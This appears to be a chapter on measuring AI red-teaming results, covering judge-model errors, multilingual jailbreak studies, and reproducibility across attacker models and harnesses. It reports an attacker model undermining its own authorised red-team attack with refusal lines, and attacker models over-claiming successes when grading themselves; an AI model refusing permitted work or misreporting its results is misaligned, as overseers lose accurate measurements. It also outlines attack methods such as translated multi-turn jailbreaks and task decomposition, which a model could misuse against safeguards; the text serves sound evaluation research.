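Having people review every reply is the best choice when there are few replies or each one matters a great deal. It avoids the judge model's errors, though people also make mistakes, and it becomes impractical when software can produce thousands of replies in an afternoon.

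A random audit gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, however bad the judge model is. Combining the 200 human labels with the model's verdicts on all 1,000 replies would narrow the margin of error slightly, from about 4 percentage points to 3.5. The main weakness is that the sample will contain only about 20 real failures, too few to estimate the judge's true positive rate precisely. People will also never see most of the failures, so an audit is more suitable for a team that wants to measure the failure rate than for one that wants to fix every failure it can find.

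Reviewing only disagreements works very well if the judges' errors are independent. In the example, people read 180 replies, and only one missed failure and nine false alarms remain. If both judges make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so people review nothing and the rate stays at 18%. Real judges do share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which its judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. On replies that all the other judges had misjudged, one judge's accuracy fell to 17%.

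A team can guard against this by reading all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, including replies that both judges passed. In the example, both judges would pass 730 replies if their errors were independent. If people read 73 of those and find one failure, the team has to count it as about ten when calculating the rate, because they read only a tenth of the replies.

Human judges should give their verdicts before they see the model's. Otherwise they may defer to it, as the students in the shopping-assistant study nearly always did when the detector flagged a failure. A second person should label part of the sample independently, and the team should record how often the two agreed before they discussed their differences.

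## Comparing results across languages

Suppose the bookshop launches its assistant in Malay. The team translates the same 200 inputs with a translation program and gives them to the assistant. Of the replies, 16 give away an ending, compared with 8 in English. The model may be easier to trick in Malay. But the program may have turned some inputs into different requests, and the judge may make more mistakes with Malay replies. To tell these explanations apart, the team has to check whether the Malay inputs make the same requests as the English ones.

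### When a translated test is the same test

A translated prompt can match the original in wording, meaning, force as a request, and relevance to the people who speak the language, but a match on one doesn't guarantee a match on the others. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives many examples of mismatches from an exercise in which government bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested two models in ten languages.

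Translators in that exercise were told to leave names, computer code and ciphers unchanged. This kept the wording close to the English, but it left English names in the Farsi prompts, mixing left-to-right and right-to-left scripts. The Canadian team that checked the Farsi replies couldn't tell how much the mixture had affected them. Translating too much can also spoil a prompt. One prompt asked the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish. The Malay version needed to keep "Hello" to preserve the meaning, but the translator changed it to "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" isn't an English word.

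A translated prompt can have roughly the same meaning as the original but sound less harmful. One English prompt used the word "forge" for imitating somebody's handwriting, but the Malay version used "menyalin", which means "copy" and sounds much more innocent. A model that refuses the English prompt but answers the Malay one may therefore have equally strong safeguards in both languages. Register matters too. The Farsi prompts were formal, but people often chat with models informally, and formal and informal Farsi differ a great deal.

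Cultural relevance concerns whether the harm exists where people speak the language. One prompt was meant to elicit copyrighted poetry, such as T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The Canadian team assessed the Cantonese replies by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where supplying the poem breaks no law because its copyright expired in 2016.

Translators can fix this by rewriting prompts around local laws, places and institutions, but then the prompts are no longer the same. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this rewriting. They machine-translated 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public English benchmark, into seven African languages and had people correct the translations. Native speakers also rewrote the 100 prompts in English for African settings, and translators translated these versions into the same seven languages. The researchers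 tested both sets in English too. The table gives the attack success rate for five of the models, averaged over the seven African languages.

| Model | Original prompts, English | Original prompts, African languages | Rewritten prompts, English | Rewritten prompts, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 15% | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 32% | 17% | 38% |
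| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4% | 11% | 8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 19% | 12% | 20% |

For GPT-4o, rewriting the prompts in English raised the success rate by 20 points, while translating the originals raised it by 12. A team that compared the original English prompts with the rewritten prompts in African languages would find a gap of 25 points and might attribute all of it to language. When both sets of prompts are rewritten, the gap is 5 points for GPT-4o, and for Opus 4.8 the gap changes direction.

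The original English prompts may also make English look unusually safe, because they have been public since 2024 and developers may have trained their models to refuse them. A fair comparison requires the same content in each language, so a team that wants locally relevant prompts also has to run them in English.

### Automated translation in both directions

Human translators are too slow for a conversation in which each message depends on the last reply. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, describe a method called MM-ART that keeps the attacker and the judge in English and leaves the rest to translation software:

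1. The software translates an opening message from English into the chosen language and sends it to the target.
2. The target replies in that language, and the software translates the reply into English.
3. The attacker model reads the English version of the conversation and writes the next message in English.
4. The software translates that message and sends it, and the cycle continues for five turns.

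The judge model then assesses the English version. A conversation counts as a successful attack if any of its five replies is unsafe. Singhania and colleagues at Amazon used 1,485 opening messages. People wrote 117 of these, models wrote 1,190, and the rest came from MultiJail, a public set of harmful prompts. The six target models were from 2024.

| Language | Attack success rate after five turns |
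|---|---|
| English | 41% |
| Spanish | 45% |
| French | 48% |
| German | 53% |
| Arabic | 59% |
| Hindi | 66% |
| Japanese | 71% |

Longer conversations widened the differences between languages. With the two smallest models left out, the rate rose from 21% after one turn to 36% after five in English, and from 34% to 62% in Japanese. Singhania and colleagues suggest that developers' safety training consists mainly of short English conversations. That fits this pattern, but they didn't test it.

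The judge read only machine translations of the models' replies. A translation can make a harmless reply look harmful, or make a reply that no native speaker could follow look clear. If translation caused the judge to flag an extra 3% of harmless replies, about 14% of otherwise safe five-turn conversations would count as successes. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference between English and Japanese, because they would have to affect about 13% of replies to raise the rate from 41% to 71% by themselves.

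The researchers checked the outgoing translations by comparing success rates for MultiJail's human translations and machine translations of the same prompts. The rates never differed by more than 5 points. The machine versions usually did slightly better in Italian, Arabic and Thai, and did visibly worse only in Bengali, the one low-resource language in the comparison. But this check covered only the first turn, and the same software translated the replies to both versions before they were judged. The check is good evidence that software can translate a short, direct prompt well enough. It provides little evidence about whether the method measures a long conversation correctly, because an error in translating the replies would have affected both rates.

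Singhania and colleagues also tried a second judge, Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for classifying unsafe content. It gave success rates four to five times lower, at about 11% overall, because it missed many violations that the first judge caught. It still flagged more failures in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese than in the other four languages. Changing the judge therefore affected the size of the difference between languages but not its direction.

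### What back-translation scores miss

A team without native speakers may check its translations by back-translation, which means translating them back into the original language and comparing the result with the original text. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, did this for prompts in four African languages, using three automatic scores. BLEU counts exact matches of words and phrases, METEOR also credits synonyms and related word forms, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare the words in context.

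BLEU shows the difficulty most clearly. It usually takes the share of single words in the new text that also appear in the original, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. When the two texts have the same length, the score is

BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose a ten-word request comes back with one word near the middle changed. Nine of the ten words still match, as do seven of the nine pairs of adjacent words, five of the eight three-word runs and three of the seven four-word runs, so the score is about 0.66. The score is the same whether "forge" comes back as "counterfeit", which preserves the request, or as "copy", which doesn't. The other two scores handle synonyms better, but they also average over the whole text, and a single word can decide whether a request is harmful.

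A bad translation can also score perfectly. Suppose the software translates "give away the ending" word for word, producing a phrase that means handing out the ending as a free gift. When it translates the phrase back, it reverses the substitution and restores the original English. The score is 1, although a native speaker would find the prompt baffling. The score also doesn't measure whether the translated prompt sounds rude, stilted or suspicious, since that depends on how people use the language.

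Marx and Dunaiski kept only prompts that scored at least one standard deviation above their language's average on all three measures. This left 55 of 537 conversations. These were probably plainer and shorter than the rest, so they may not represent the full set. The threshold also varied between languages. An isiXhosa prompt needed a BLEU score of only about 0.60 to qualify, below the average for all the Afrikaans prompts (0.67). Back-translation is more useful as an aid to people than as a filter. For TukaBench, native speakers corrected and adapted the translations first, and the lead author then used back-translations to check that they kept the local references.

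### The joint exercise in ten languages

The Malay and Farsi examples come from an earlier exercise by much the same group of governments that later tested AI agents. It used single prompts to test two chat models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarised the work in February 2025, and the full report followed in January 2026. The results therefore describe models that are now well over two generations old.

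The English set had 699 prompts on five kinds of harm: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, meaning prompts that try to override earlier instructions, for example to extract a password. Machines and people produced more than 6,000 translations. A third model judged every reply, and each national team then labelled the replies in its own languages. Where the model's and the team's labels differed, the team's label counted.

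One model gave acceptable replies 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, according to the human labels. Every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English. Vij and colleagues conclude that safeguards are slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but the differences varied by type of harm. They were largest for jailbreaking, where about half of at least one model's replies were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored lower than the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

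| Language | Disagreement between people and the judge model | Comparison with English |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Jailbreaking prompts succeeded 64% of the time against 26% on one model, and 33% against 23% on the other |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Many incoherent replies, and one model answered in English over 75% of the time |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | Fewer acceptable replies from both models |
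| Farsi | 8.9% | 21 of 496 replies were unacceptable where the English one was acceptable |
| French | 8.3% | About 1 point apart on average, but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking |
| Korean | 6.7% | 98 jailbreaking prompts succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English |
| Malay | 5% or less | Safeguards generally weaker |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | No clear difference, but no jailbreaking prompts |
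| Kiswahili | 5% or less | Results for the two models up to 31 points apart |

The Korean result is the most convincing because it comes from comparing the same prompt in both languages. Each language had only one run, so some verdicts would have differed by chance, but chance alone would have split the 127 differing cases roughly evenly, not 98 to 29. The Korean team excluded from the 127 another 19 cases in which the replies were equivalent and only the verdicts differed.

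The averages for whole languages are harder to compare because some languages had easier tests. The Cantonese set covered only privacy and intellectual property, and most languages did best on intellectual property. The Farsi set, like the Cantonese one, had no jailbreaking prompts. Because the prompts differed so much, the averages don't show that Cantonese safeguards are stronger than Japanese ones.

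Models also often replied in a different language from the prompt. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% in Mandarin. When a model replies in English, it isn't clear which language's safeguards the prompt tested.

The judge model's errors could have distorted the comparison further. On 400 Japanese prompts from one benchmark, people found 81 unacceptable replies from one model and 30 from the other. The judge flagged only 41 and 11 of these, and it flagged no acceptable replies. A team relying on the judge would therefore have greatly underestimated the models' failure rates in Japanese, at 10% and 3% instead of the 20% and 8% that people found.

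The most common judging mistake, in Japanese and other languages, was to accept a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one Telugu case, a model listed steps for a deceptive advertising campaign, and the judge accepted the reply because it included a short section on ethics.

Disagreement in the table probably covers two labels, one for whether a reply was acceptable and one for whether it was a refusal. The French team agreed with the judge on acceptability 97% of the time, so disagreement on that label alone wouldn't produce a gap of 8.3%. Refusals were often hard to recognise because the models tended to avoid a blunt "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi. The judge usually detected a Farsi refusal only if it came at the start of the reply. Some of the largest gaps may therefore come from misreading polite refusals, which matters less than missing harmful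 replies.

The human labels had weaknesses too. The Japanese team could see which model had written each reply and what the judge had decided, and recommends hiding both in future. Many languages had only one or two annotators. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and one changed verdicts on a second reading.

### People against machine-translated scripts

Marx and Dunaiski compared automated and human attacks in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. For the automated attacks, software replayed 55 conversations that had worked as jailbreaks in an earlier English study, using Google Translate for the four African languages. For the human attacks, native speakers corrected the opening message and then continued the conversation themselves. They had the first five English prompts as a guide and a limit of ten messages. Averaged over languages, automated attacks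 succeeded 59.8% of the time and human attacks 75.8%. The researchers conclude that translation quality is the critical factor.

| Language | Automated | People | Gain in points | Range between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 | 79% to 94% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 | 87% to 91% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 | One person |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 | 29% to 79% |
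| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 | 37% to 74% |

The English results weaken that conclusion. No translation was needed in English, yet people still gained 15.3 points, probably because they, unlike the script, could adapt to the replies. The average gain in the four African languages was smaller, at 11.5 points. If better translation had added much to the effect of adapting, the gains in isiZulu and isiXhosa, where the machine translations were worst, should have been larger than the gain in English.

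English also had less room to improve. The gain in success rate from using people equalled more than half of the automated attack's failure rate in English, but about a quarter of it in isiZulu and isiXhosa. Native speakers did not close the gap between languages. The success rate in isiZulu was 24 percentage points lower than in English for the automated attack and 26 points lower for people.

Besides translation and adaptation, the two arms differed in which models they attacked. The automated attacks ran against seven models, but people attacked only three: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a version of Grok. Leaving out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant of the seven, would raise the human success rate, while leaving out GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, the two most vulnerable, would lower it. The paper doesn't compare the arms on the same three models, so the net effect is unclear.

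Human and automated attacks were also judged differently. In the human sessions, the attacker decided whether the attack had worked and could end the conversation on that basis. For the automated attacks, an annotator classified the replies, partly from back-translations into English. If the translator conducting the human attacks used a broad definition of harm, the human success rate would therefore rise even if the attacks were no better.

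The headline gain of 16 points, from 59.8% for automated attacks to 75.8% for people, is also larger than the table implies. The automated figure is the plain average of the five languages. The plain average for people is 72.1%, which makes the gain 12.3 points. The 75.8% figure probably gives more weight to languages in which people held more conversations, such as Afrikaans, which had the highest success rate. The paper's conclusion gives different figures, 77.1% for people and 59.5% for automated attacks.

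Differences between translators are large enough to change how the results are interpreted. The three isiZulu speakers succeeded 29%, about 77% and 79% of the time. The paper reports the lowest and highest figures, and the middle one is calculated from the average. The weakest speaker did much worse than the software. Without that person, the isiZulu gain would be 29 points, nearly twice the English one, and the case for translation quality would look strong. Leaving out the lowest scorer in isiXhosa has a similar effect. There is no good reason to exclude anyone, but a conclusion that depends on one person in each language isn't secure. The single Kiswahili speaker held only 30 conversations, so the gain of 1 point provides almost no evidence about Kiswahili.

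Marx and Dunaiski make two further arguments. The first is that success rates in the automated attacks rose with the translation scores, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. Correlations that high probably come from comparing a handful of language averages, and if Google translates a language badly, the target model probably understands it badly too. The second is that replies in isiZulu and isiXhosa were more often irrelevant or garbled. This is better evidence, but it supports only the narrower claim that the low automated success rates in those languages don't show strong safeguards. It doesn't show that better wording produced the gains that people made.

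An extra arm would separate the two effects. Native speakers would correct every line of the script, and software would replay the corrected version without changing it. The total gain then splits into two parts:

people − machine script = (corrected script − machine script) + (people − corrected script)

The first bracket measures the gain from better translation, and the second measures the gain from adaptation. Every arm would need the same models and a judge who hadn't conducted the attack, and each language would need far more than three translators. The Kean University study, which replayed one English script in five languages, could use a corrected script in the same way. On the existing evidence, adaptation probably accounts for most of the gain in English and Afrikaans, but nobody can yet say how much of the gain in isiZulu and isiXhosa comes from each.

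### Are low-resource languages easier to attack?

Many researchers believe that a model's safeguards are weaker in low-resource languages, which have little training text. Marx and Dunaiski count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The belief goes back to 2023, when Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful prompts into languages such as isiZulu. That year, Deng and colleagues reported that a version of GPT-3.5 gave harmful replies to 83% of Kiswahili prompts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, still describes safety training as prone to degrade outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages.

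Translation alone has become a much weaker attack. Marx and Dunaiski sent 47 prompts from Deng's collection to seven later models, one message at a time. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time (17% in isiZulu and 13% in Kiswahili). Every model still did best in English. The differences in harmful replies between languages weren't statistically significant (p = 0.089), but 47 prompts are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

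#### Agents in seven languages

Talokar and colleagues tested agents on 44 harmful scenarios, each worded four ways, in English and six other languages. In their system, STING, one model writes a plan in English that divides the harmful task into innocent-looking steps. An attacker model then pursues those steps in a conversation with the agent, using the chosen language.

They compared languages by hazard, the chance that a strategy works given that all earlier ones failed. For the same goal and the same strategy number *s*, the hazard ratio is

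HR = h(s | language) / h(s | English)

A ratio of 2 means that each new strategy is about twice as likely to succeed as in English. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals.

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.73 to 1.38 | 0.84 to 1.29 |
| French | 0.95 to 1.44 | 0.84 to 1.53 | 1.04 to 1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73 to 1.16 | 0.83 to 1.65 | 1.11 to 1.79 |
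| Hindi | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 1.95 | 0.94 to 1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80 to 1.35 | 0.79 to 1.47 | 1.18 to 2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44 to 0.74 | 0.87 to 1.69 | 0.72 to 1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, when chance alone would produce about one such interval. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to attack in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while Qwen3-Next was harder to attack in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences, although its intervals are too wide to rule out sizeable ones. The results give no sign that safeguards are generally weaker in languages with less training text.

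Qwen's low ratio in Telugu may not reflect better safeguards. In the conversation logs, the agent used its tools in the harmful task, but the output didn't achieve the goal, so the attack didn't count as complete. On a separate score for partial progress, Telugu was among Qwen's two worst languages. The attacker was also a Qwen model, and it may be less persuasive in Telugu.

The agents scored about as well on harmless tasks in every language, so a general loss of ability can't explain the results. The researchers also considered whether errors by the judge models could explain them. People checked the judges' verdicts and found few errors. But the 260 verdicts they checked on whether a step was complete came from seven languages, about 37 each, which is too few to show that the judge was equally reliable in all of them.

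#### Replies that neither refuse nor help

A model that misunderstands a prompt may answer a different question or produce gibberish. If the only labels are success and failure, such a reply counts as a failed attack and makes the model look safe. In the joint exercise, annotators often marked Telugu replies as harmless because the replies were unrelated to the prompt.

Akinode and colleagues added a third label, "deflected", for replies that neither refuse nor give the harmful help. Averaged over 16 models, the attack success rate was only slightly higher in African languages than in English (17.2% versus 15.8%). Refusals fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in African languages, while deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. Most of the replies that stopped being refusals became irrelevant or incoherent rather than harmful.

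The average combines very different results across models. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 14% to 33%, while Grok-4's fell from 23% to 9%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each changed by less than 2 points. These tests used single prompts without any attack technique. Adding an automated attack that scrambles some letters raised the success rates and turned some deflections into harmful replies.

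The researchers used GPT-4.1 as the judge, which is a serious weakness in these languages. Three native speakers per language labelled the replies of five models to 50 prompts. The judge agreed with their majority verdict only 65% of the time, ranging from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Kiswahili. The speakers marked 33% of those replies as jailbroken, while the judge's average for the same five models on the full set of prompts was about 18%. The 50 prompts may have been unusually effective, but the judge may also have missed many harmful replies. People labelled no English replies, so it is uncertain whether the true rates are as close as 15.8% and 17.2%.

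The human labels also show how much the ranking of languages depends on the treatment of deflections. The last column excludes deflected replies and gives the share of the remaining replies that were jailbroken.

| Language | Refused | Jailbroken | Deflected | Jailbroken, without deflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 32% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 53% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 53% |
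| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 56% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 45% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 59% |

Amharic has the lowest success rate of the six languages on the ordinary measure and the highest when deflections are excluded. The ordinary measure is the right one for estimating the harm an Amharic speaker could obtain from these models. The rate without deflections, in the last column, roughly measures the safeguards, but the prompts a model understands may differ in other ways from those it doesn't. Amharic has about as much training text as Hausa, so that doesn't explain the difference. Akinode and colleagues suspect the cause is its script, which models split into many more tokens than the Latin alphabet.

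There is good evidence that models refuse less often in many low-resource languages. The evidence that they give more harmful help in these languages is mixed, and varies with the model, the kind of attack and the judge. The amount of training text in a language is also a poor predictor of these results by itself. Japanese, which has plenty, had the highest attack success rate in MM-ART and some of the worst jailbreaking results in the joint exercise. Afrikaans and Kiswahili have equal shares of Common Crawl but differed by 7 points in the automated attacks.

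A low attack success rate may not last if it comes from the model misunderstanding the prompts. When given the Amharic versions of prompts that TukaBench's contributors wrote about African settings, Grok-3 deflected about half and gave harmful replies to 13%. Its successor, Grok-4.3, deflected only 27% and gave harmful replies to 18%, although harmful replies became less common in most of the other languages.

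## What it takes for another team to get the same result

One team found the rise in harmful Amharic replies between Grok-3 and Grok-4.3, using its own prompts and judge model. To try to confirm a result like this, a second team could rerun the same inputs and check whether the outputs match, repeat the procedure and check whether the rate of harmful replies is similar, or use its own attackers and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

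A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. The bookshop's test found leaks in 8 of 200 replies, covering 6 of the 40 novels. Suppose the team sends the same 200 inputs a week later and gets 9 leaks, only 3 of them from inputs that leaked before. The output has changed, but the leak rate is practically the same. A second team then writes its own attacks under the same threat model, again with five attempts per novel, and extracts the endings of 22 novels. This contradicts the first team's conclusion that the assistant seldom gives away an ending, even though the first team's leak rate was repeatable.

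Whether two teams agree also depends on how they word the conclusion. If the shop had decided beforehand not to launch with leaks in more than 5% of novels, results of 15% and 55% would both rule out a launch.

### When the target changes

Random sampling and rounding differences usually prevent identical output. They have less effect on a rate measured over several hundred attempts, because chance differences partly cancel out.

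An unannounced update to the model, its system prompt or its filters can change the attack success rate. A team can catch some of these changes by sending a fixed set of inputs many times at the start and end of an exercise and comparing the refusal rates. The team can't tell from the replies alone whether the provider changed the model or the filter.

Once a provider retires a model, outsiders can't repeat the test. They can test its successor, but a different result doesn't refute the original. Anyone with a copy of an open model can keep running it, though two hosting services may run it differently. For example, one may store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory.

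Teams can get different results even when they test the same open model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot in which government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B in late 2024. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore's team measured an accuracy of 89.9%, the British team 94.8% and the American team 96.4%. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight.

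The teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their scripts extracted the final answer from the replies in different ways and allowed replies of different lengths. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. Rerunning Singapore's original code would probably have given about 89.9% each time, because rerunning a procedure repeats its mistakes.

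On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The American team had the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving the instructions. The model scored 82.7 with the American team's prompts, 77.5 with Singapore's and 73.3 with the UK's. The equivalent in red-teaming would be one team refining its attacks for longer than another. The institutes suggested registering experiment plans in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. The teams' results differed even though nobody attacked the model in this pilot, and attackers would add more variation.

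### Two attacking models against one support bot

Humanbound, a company that tests AI agents, compared two models as attackers. *DeepSeek vs OpenAI* (Blanco, 2026) summarises the company's own post about the experiment. The target was a customer-support bot that ran on GPT-4o mini and could look up orders and issue refunds. It had data on only two real orders, and its system prompt included an instruction to resolve cases in as few steps as possible. Each attacking model held two rounds of 97 conversations, each up to eight turns long.

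An attack succeeded if the bot issued a refund for an order that didn't exist. Humanbound checked for this in the log of the bot's tool calls and ignored its judge model's score, so judging errors can explain little of the result.

With 97 conversations per run, chance alone will move the rate by several points. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible underlying rates. For an observed rate *p* in *n* attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

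[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

| Attacking model | Run | Successes out of 97 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 41 | 42% | 33% to 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2 | 50 | 52% | 42% to 61% |
| gpt-6-luna | 1 | 7 | 7% | 4% to 14% |
| gpt-6-luna | 2 | 10 | 10% | 6% to 18% |

The difference between DeepSeek's two runs is 9 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to +23. Two runs with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much about one time in five. Chance explains the 3-point difference between luna's runs even more easily. The gap between the two models is far too large to be due to chance. It is 32 points, with an interval from 20 to 44, even when DeepSeek's worse run is compared with luna's better one.

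These calculations assume the conversations are independent, which may be false because one tool probably used similar strategies in many of them. Even if the 97 conversations held only as much information as 24 independent ones, chance would produce a 32-point gap only about 1% of the time.

DeepSeek's second run also did not exactly repeat its first. The two runs used different hosting services, one of which stored the model at reduced precision. The first run had 580 attacking messages and the second had 776, exactly eight for each of the 97 conversations. If the 9-point rise was more than chance, the change of host or the extra messages could have caused it.

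The OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, sometimes worked against its own attack by adding lines that told the bot not to issue a refund unless certain details had been confirmed. In its first run, 48 of the 97 conversations contained a message whose last paragraph opened with a phrase such as "I can't", and in its second run 34 did. DeepSeek wrote one such message across its two runs. These refusals don't seem to explain the whole gap between the two models' success rates. Even if all of luna's successes came from conversations without a refusal, its success rate in those conversations would be 14% in the first run and 16% in the second, still far below DeepSeek's.

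A team that tested this bot with luna as the attacker would find that it failed in less than about a tenth of conversations, while a team that used DeepSeek would see it fail in about half. Each team could repeat its own result, but the two would probably disagree about whether to let the bot handle refunds. A report therefore has to give the name and version of both the attacking model and the target.

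### The software that runs the attacker

An attacking model works inside agent software, often called a harness, which assembles each prompt, passes on tool calls and keeps the conversation going. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026) describes in detail how the security company Lasso tested how much this software matters. Lasso ran five attacking models under two harnesses, the open-source deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, and kept the attackers' instructions, tools and targets the same. Each of the ten combinations attempted 20 missions five times, for a total of 1,000 runs.

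Averaged over all the models, the two harnesses, deepagents and the Claude SDK, had almost the same success rate. But Kimi K2.6 succeeded in 22 of 100 planned runs with deepagents and in only one of 100 with the Claude SDK. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) gives the higher rate as roughly 24%, perhaps because Lasso left out some runs. With either figure, the difference is much too large to be explained by chance.

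Kimi averaged 14.3 turns per attack under deepagents but only 1.0 under the SDK. The SDK uses Anthropic's message format, so Lasso had to translate it for other companies' models, and the translation cut the attacks short. A team with only the SDK could have reported that its targets resisted 99% of Kimi's attacks, even though those attacks ended after about one turn.

A filter on the attacker's side had a similar effect. Lasso reached its attacking models through Microsoft's cloud service Azure, which screened the requests. On four missions with GPT-5.4 as the attacker, Azure blocked around 20 attacks under deepagents and none under the SDK, because the two harnesses formatted their requests differently. Each mission had five runs, 20 in total, so the filter probably stopped nearly all the deepagents runs. If a team logs these as failed attacks, the target will seem more resistant than it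 is.

Two teams could report the same success rate and still disagree about the target's weaknesses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a similar overall success rate under both harnesses, but one harness worked much better for extracting system prompts and the other for eliciting harmful content. Lasso suggests that the order of text in the prompt is responsible, since deepagents adds about 7,000 characters after the user's instructions, while the SDK puts most of its material in its tool descriptions. The experiment didn't test that explanation separately.

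Lasso sells automated red-teaming (Elkaim, 2026, *Introducing Lasso's Expanded Automated AI Red Teaming*) and Humanbound also sells tests, so both companies benefit if customers believe that one test with one set-up isn't enough. The largest gaps they report are still hard to dismiss, because they far exceed chance and Lasso traced Kimi's to a specific fault. There is also some support from outside the AI testing industry. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two configurations of the software around a coding agent on three benchmarks and found that the agent's success changed although the model didn't. That study concerned programming, so it doesn't show how large the effect is on attacks.

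Michael Sromin, an engineer at Lasso, recommends reporting the model and the harness version together and changing only one component at a time. Sromin also recommends measuring losses from translating between formats separately, so that readers don't mistake them for weak attacks.

### When the judge changes

A new version of a judge model can change the attack success rate even if every reply is the same. Suppose the bookshop's failure rate rises from 4% in March to 9% in June, and the judge was updated in between. If the team kept the March transcripts, it can score them again with the June judge. A rate of 8% on the old replies would mean that the judge caused most of the rise. Without the transcripts, the team couldn't separate the effect of the new judge from that of any change in the target.

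Lasso's attackers also judged their own attacks. They claimed 303 successes, of which 155 were false, and missed 30 real ones. According to Sromin, self-grading would have given a success rate of about 42% when the true rate was 25%. These figures imply 178 real successes in roughly 700 runs, so the comparison apparently doesn't cover all 1,000. Sromin advises planting a secret string in the target wherever possible, because software can then detect a leak by exact match.

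### Making the human part repeatable

The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) notes that automated tools can repeat an attack exactly but can't go beyond the attacks prepared for them. People can respond to what the target does, but their results depend on their knowledge and skill. A person can't repeat an exploratory conversation exactly, so a team should aim for a similar rate from similar people under the same rules.

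Every tester should get the same written brief, with the same goals, success criterion, examples and permitted tools. A time limit, such as 20 minutes per goal, keeps some testers from spending far longer than others. The stopping rule should state what testers do after an apparent success, because a tester who stops there will have stopped too early if the judge later rejects the reply. The order in which testers attack the models should be random. If everyone attacks model A first and model B second, B may look weaker only because the testers have had practice.

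Each cell of the design, meaning each combination of target, language and type of harm, needs several testers. In the African-language study, three isiZulu speakers had success rates from 29% to 79%. More attempts by one person don't reduce that kind of variation. If *m* testers each make *n* attempts, the standard error of their average success rate is

√(τ²/m + v/(mn))

Here τ is the standard deviation of the testers' underlying success rates, and *v* is the average chance variance of a single attempt. Suppose testers succeed half the time on average and τ is 20 percentage points, which makes *v* 0.21. One tester making 50 attempts gives a standard error of about 21 points. Increasing that tester's attempts to 500 only reduces it to 20, but dividing the original 50 attempts among five testers reduces it to 11.

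A full transcript of every session, including the failed ones, lets a second team see whether its testers used the same approaches. It also lets other people judge the replies later without knowing who made the attack.

### Replaying human conversations

Software can resend a human tester's messages to another target or to a new version of the same one. This keeps the attacker's side of the test identical and takes almost no human effort. But the tester wrote each message after the first in response to a particular reply. For example, if a bookshop customer asks the assistant to say more about the gardener it mentioned, the question makes no sense when the new version hasn't mentioned a gardener.

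A low success rate on replay shows only that the new target resists those particular messages, and people who can adapt would probably do better. Teams should log the first turn at which the new reply differs in a way that matters, such as a refusal instead of an answer. If most conversations diverge at turn two, the later messages hardly tested the target. A person or an attacker model can take over from that point, but the team should count the rest of the conversation separately, as a new attack.

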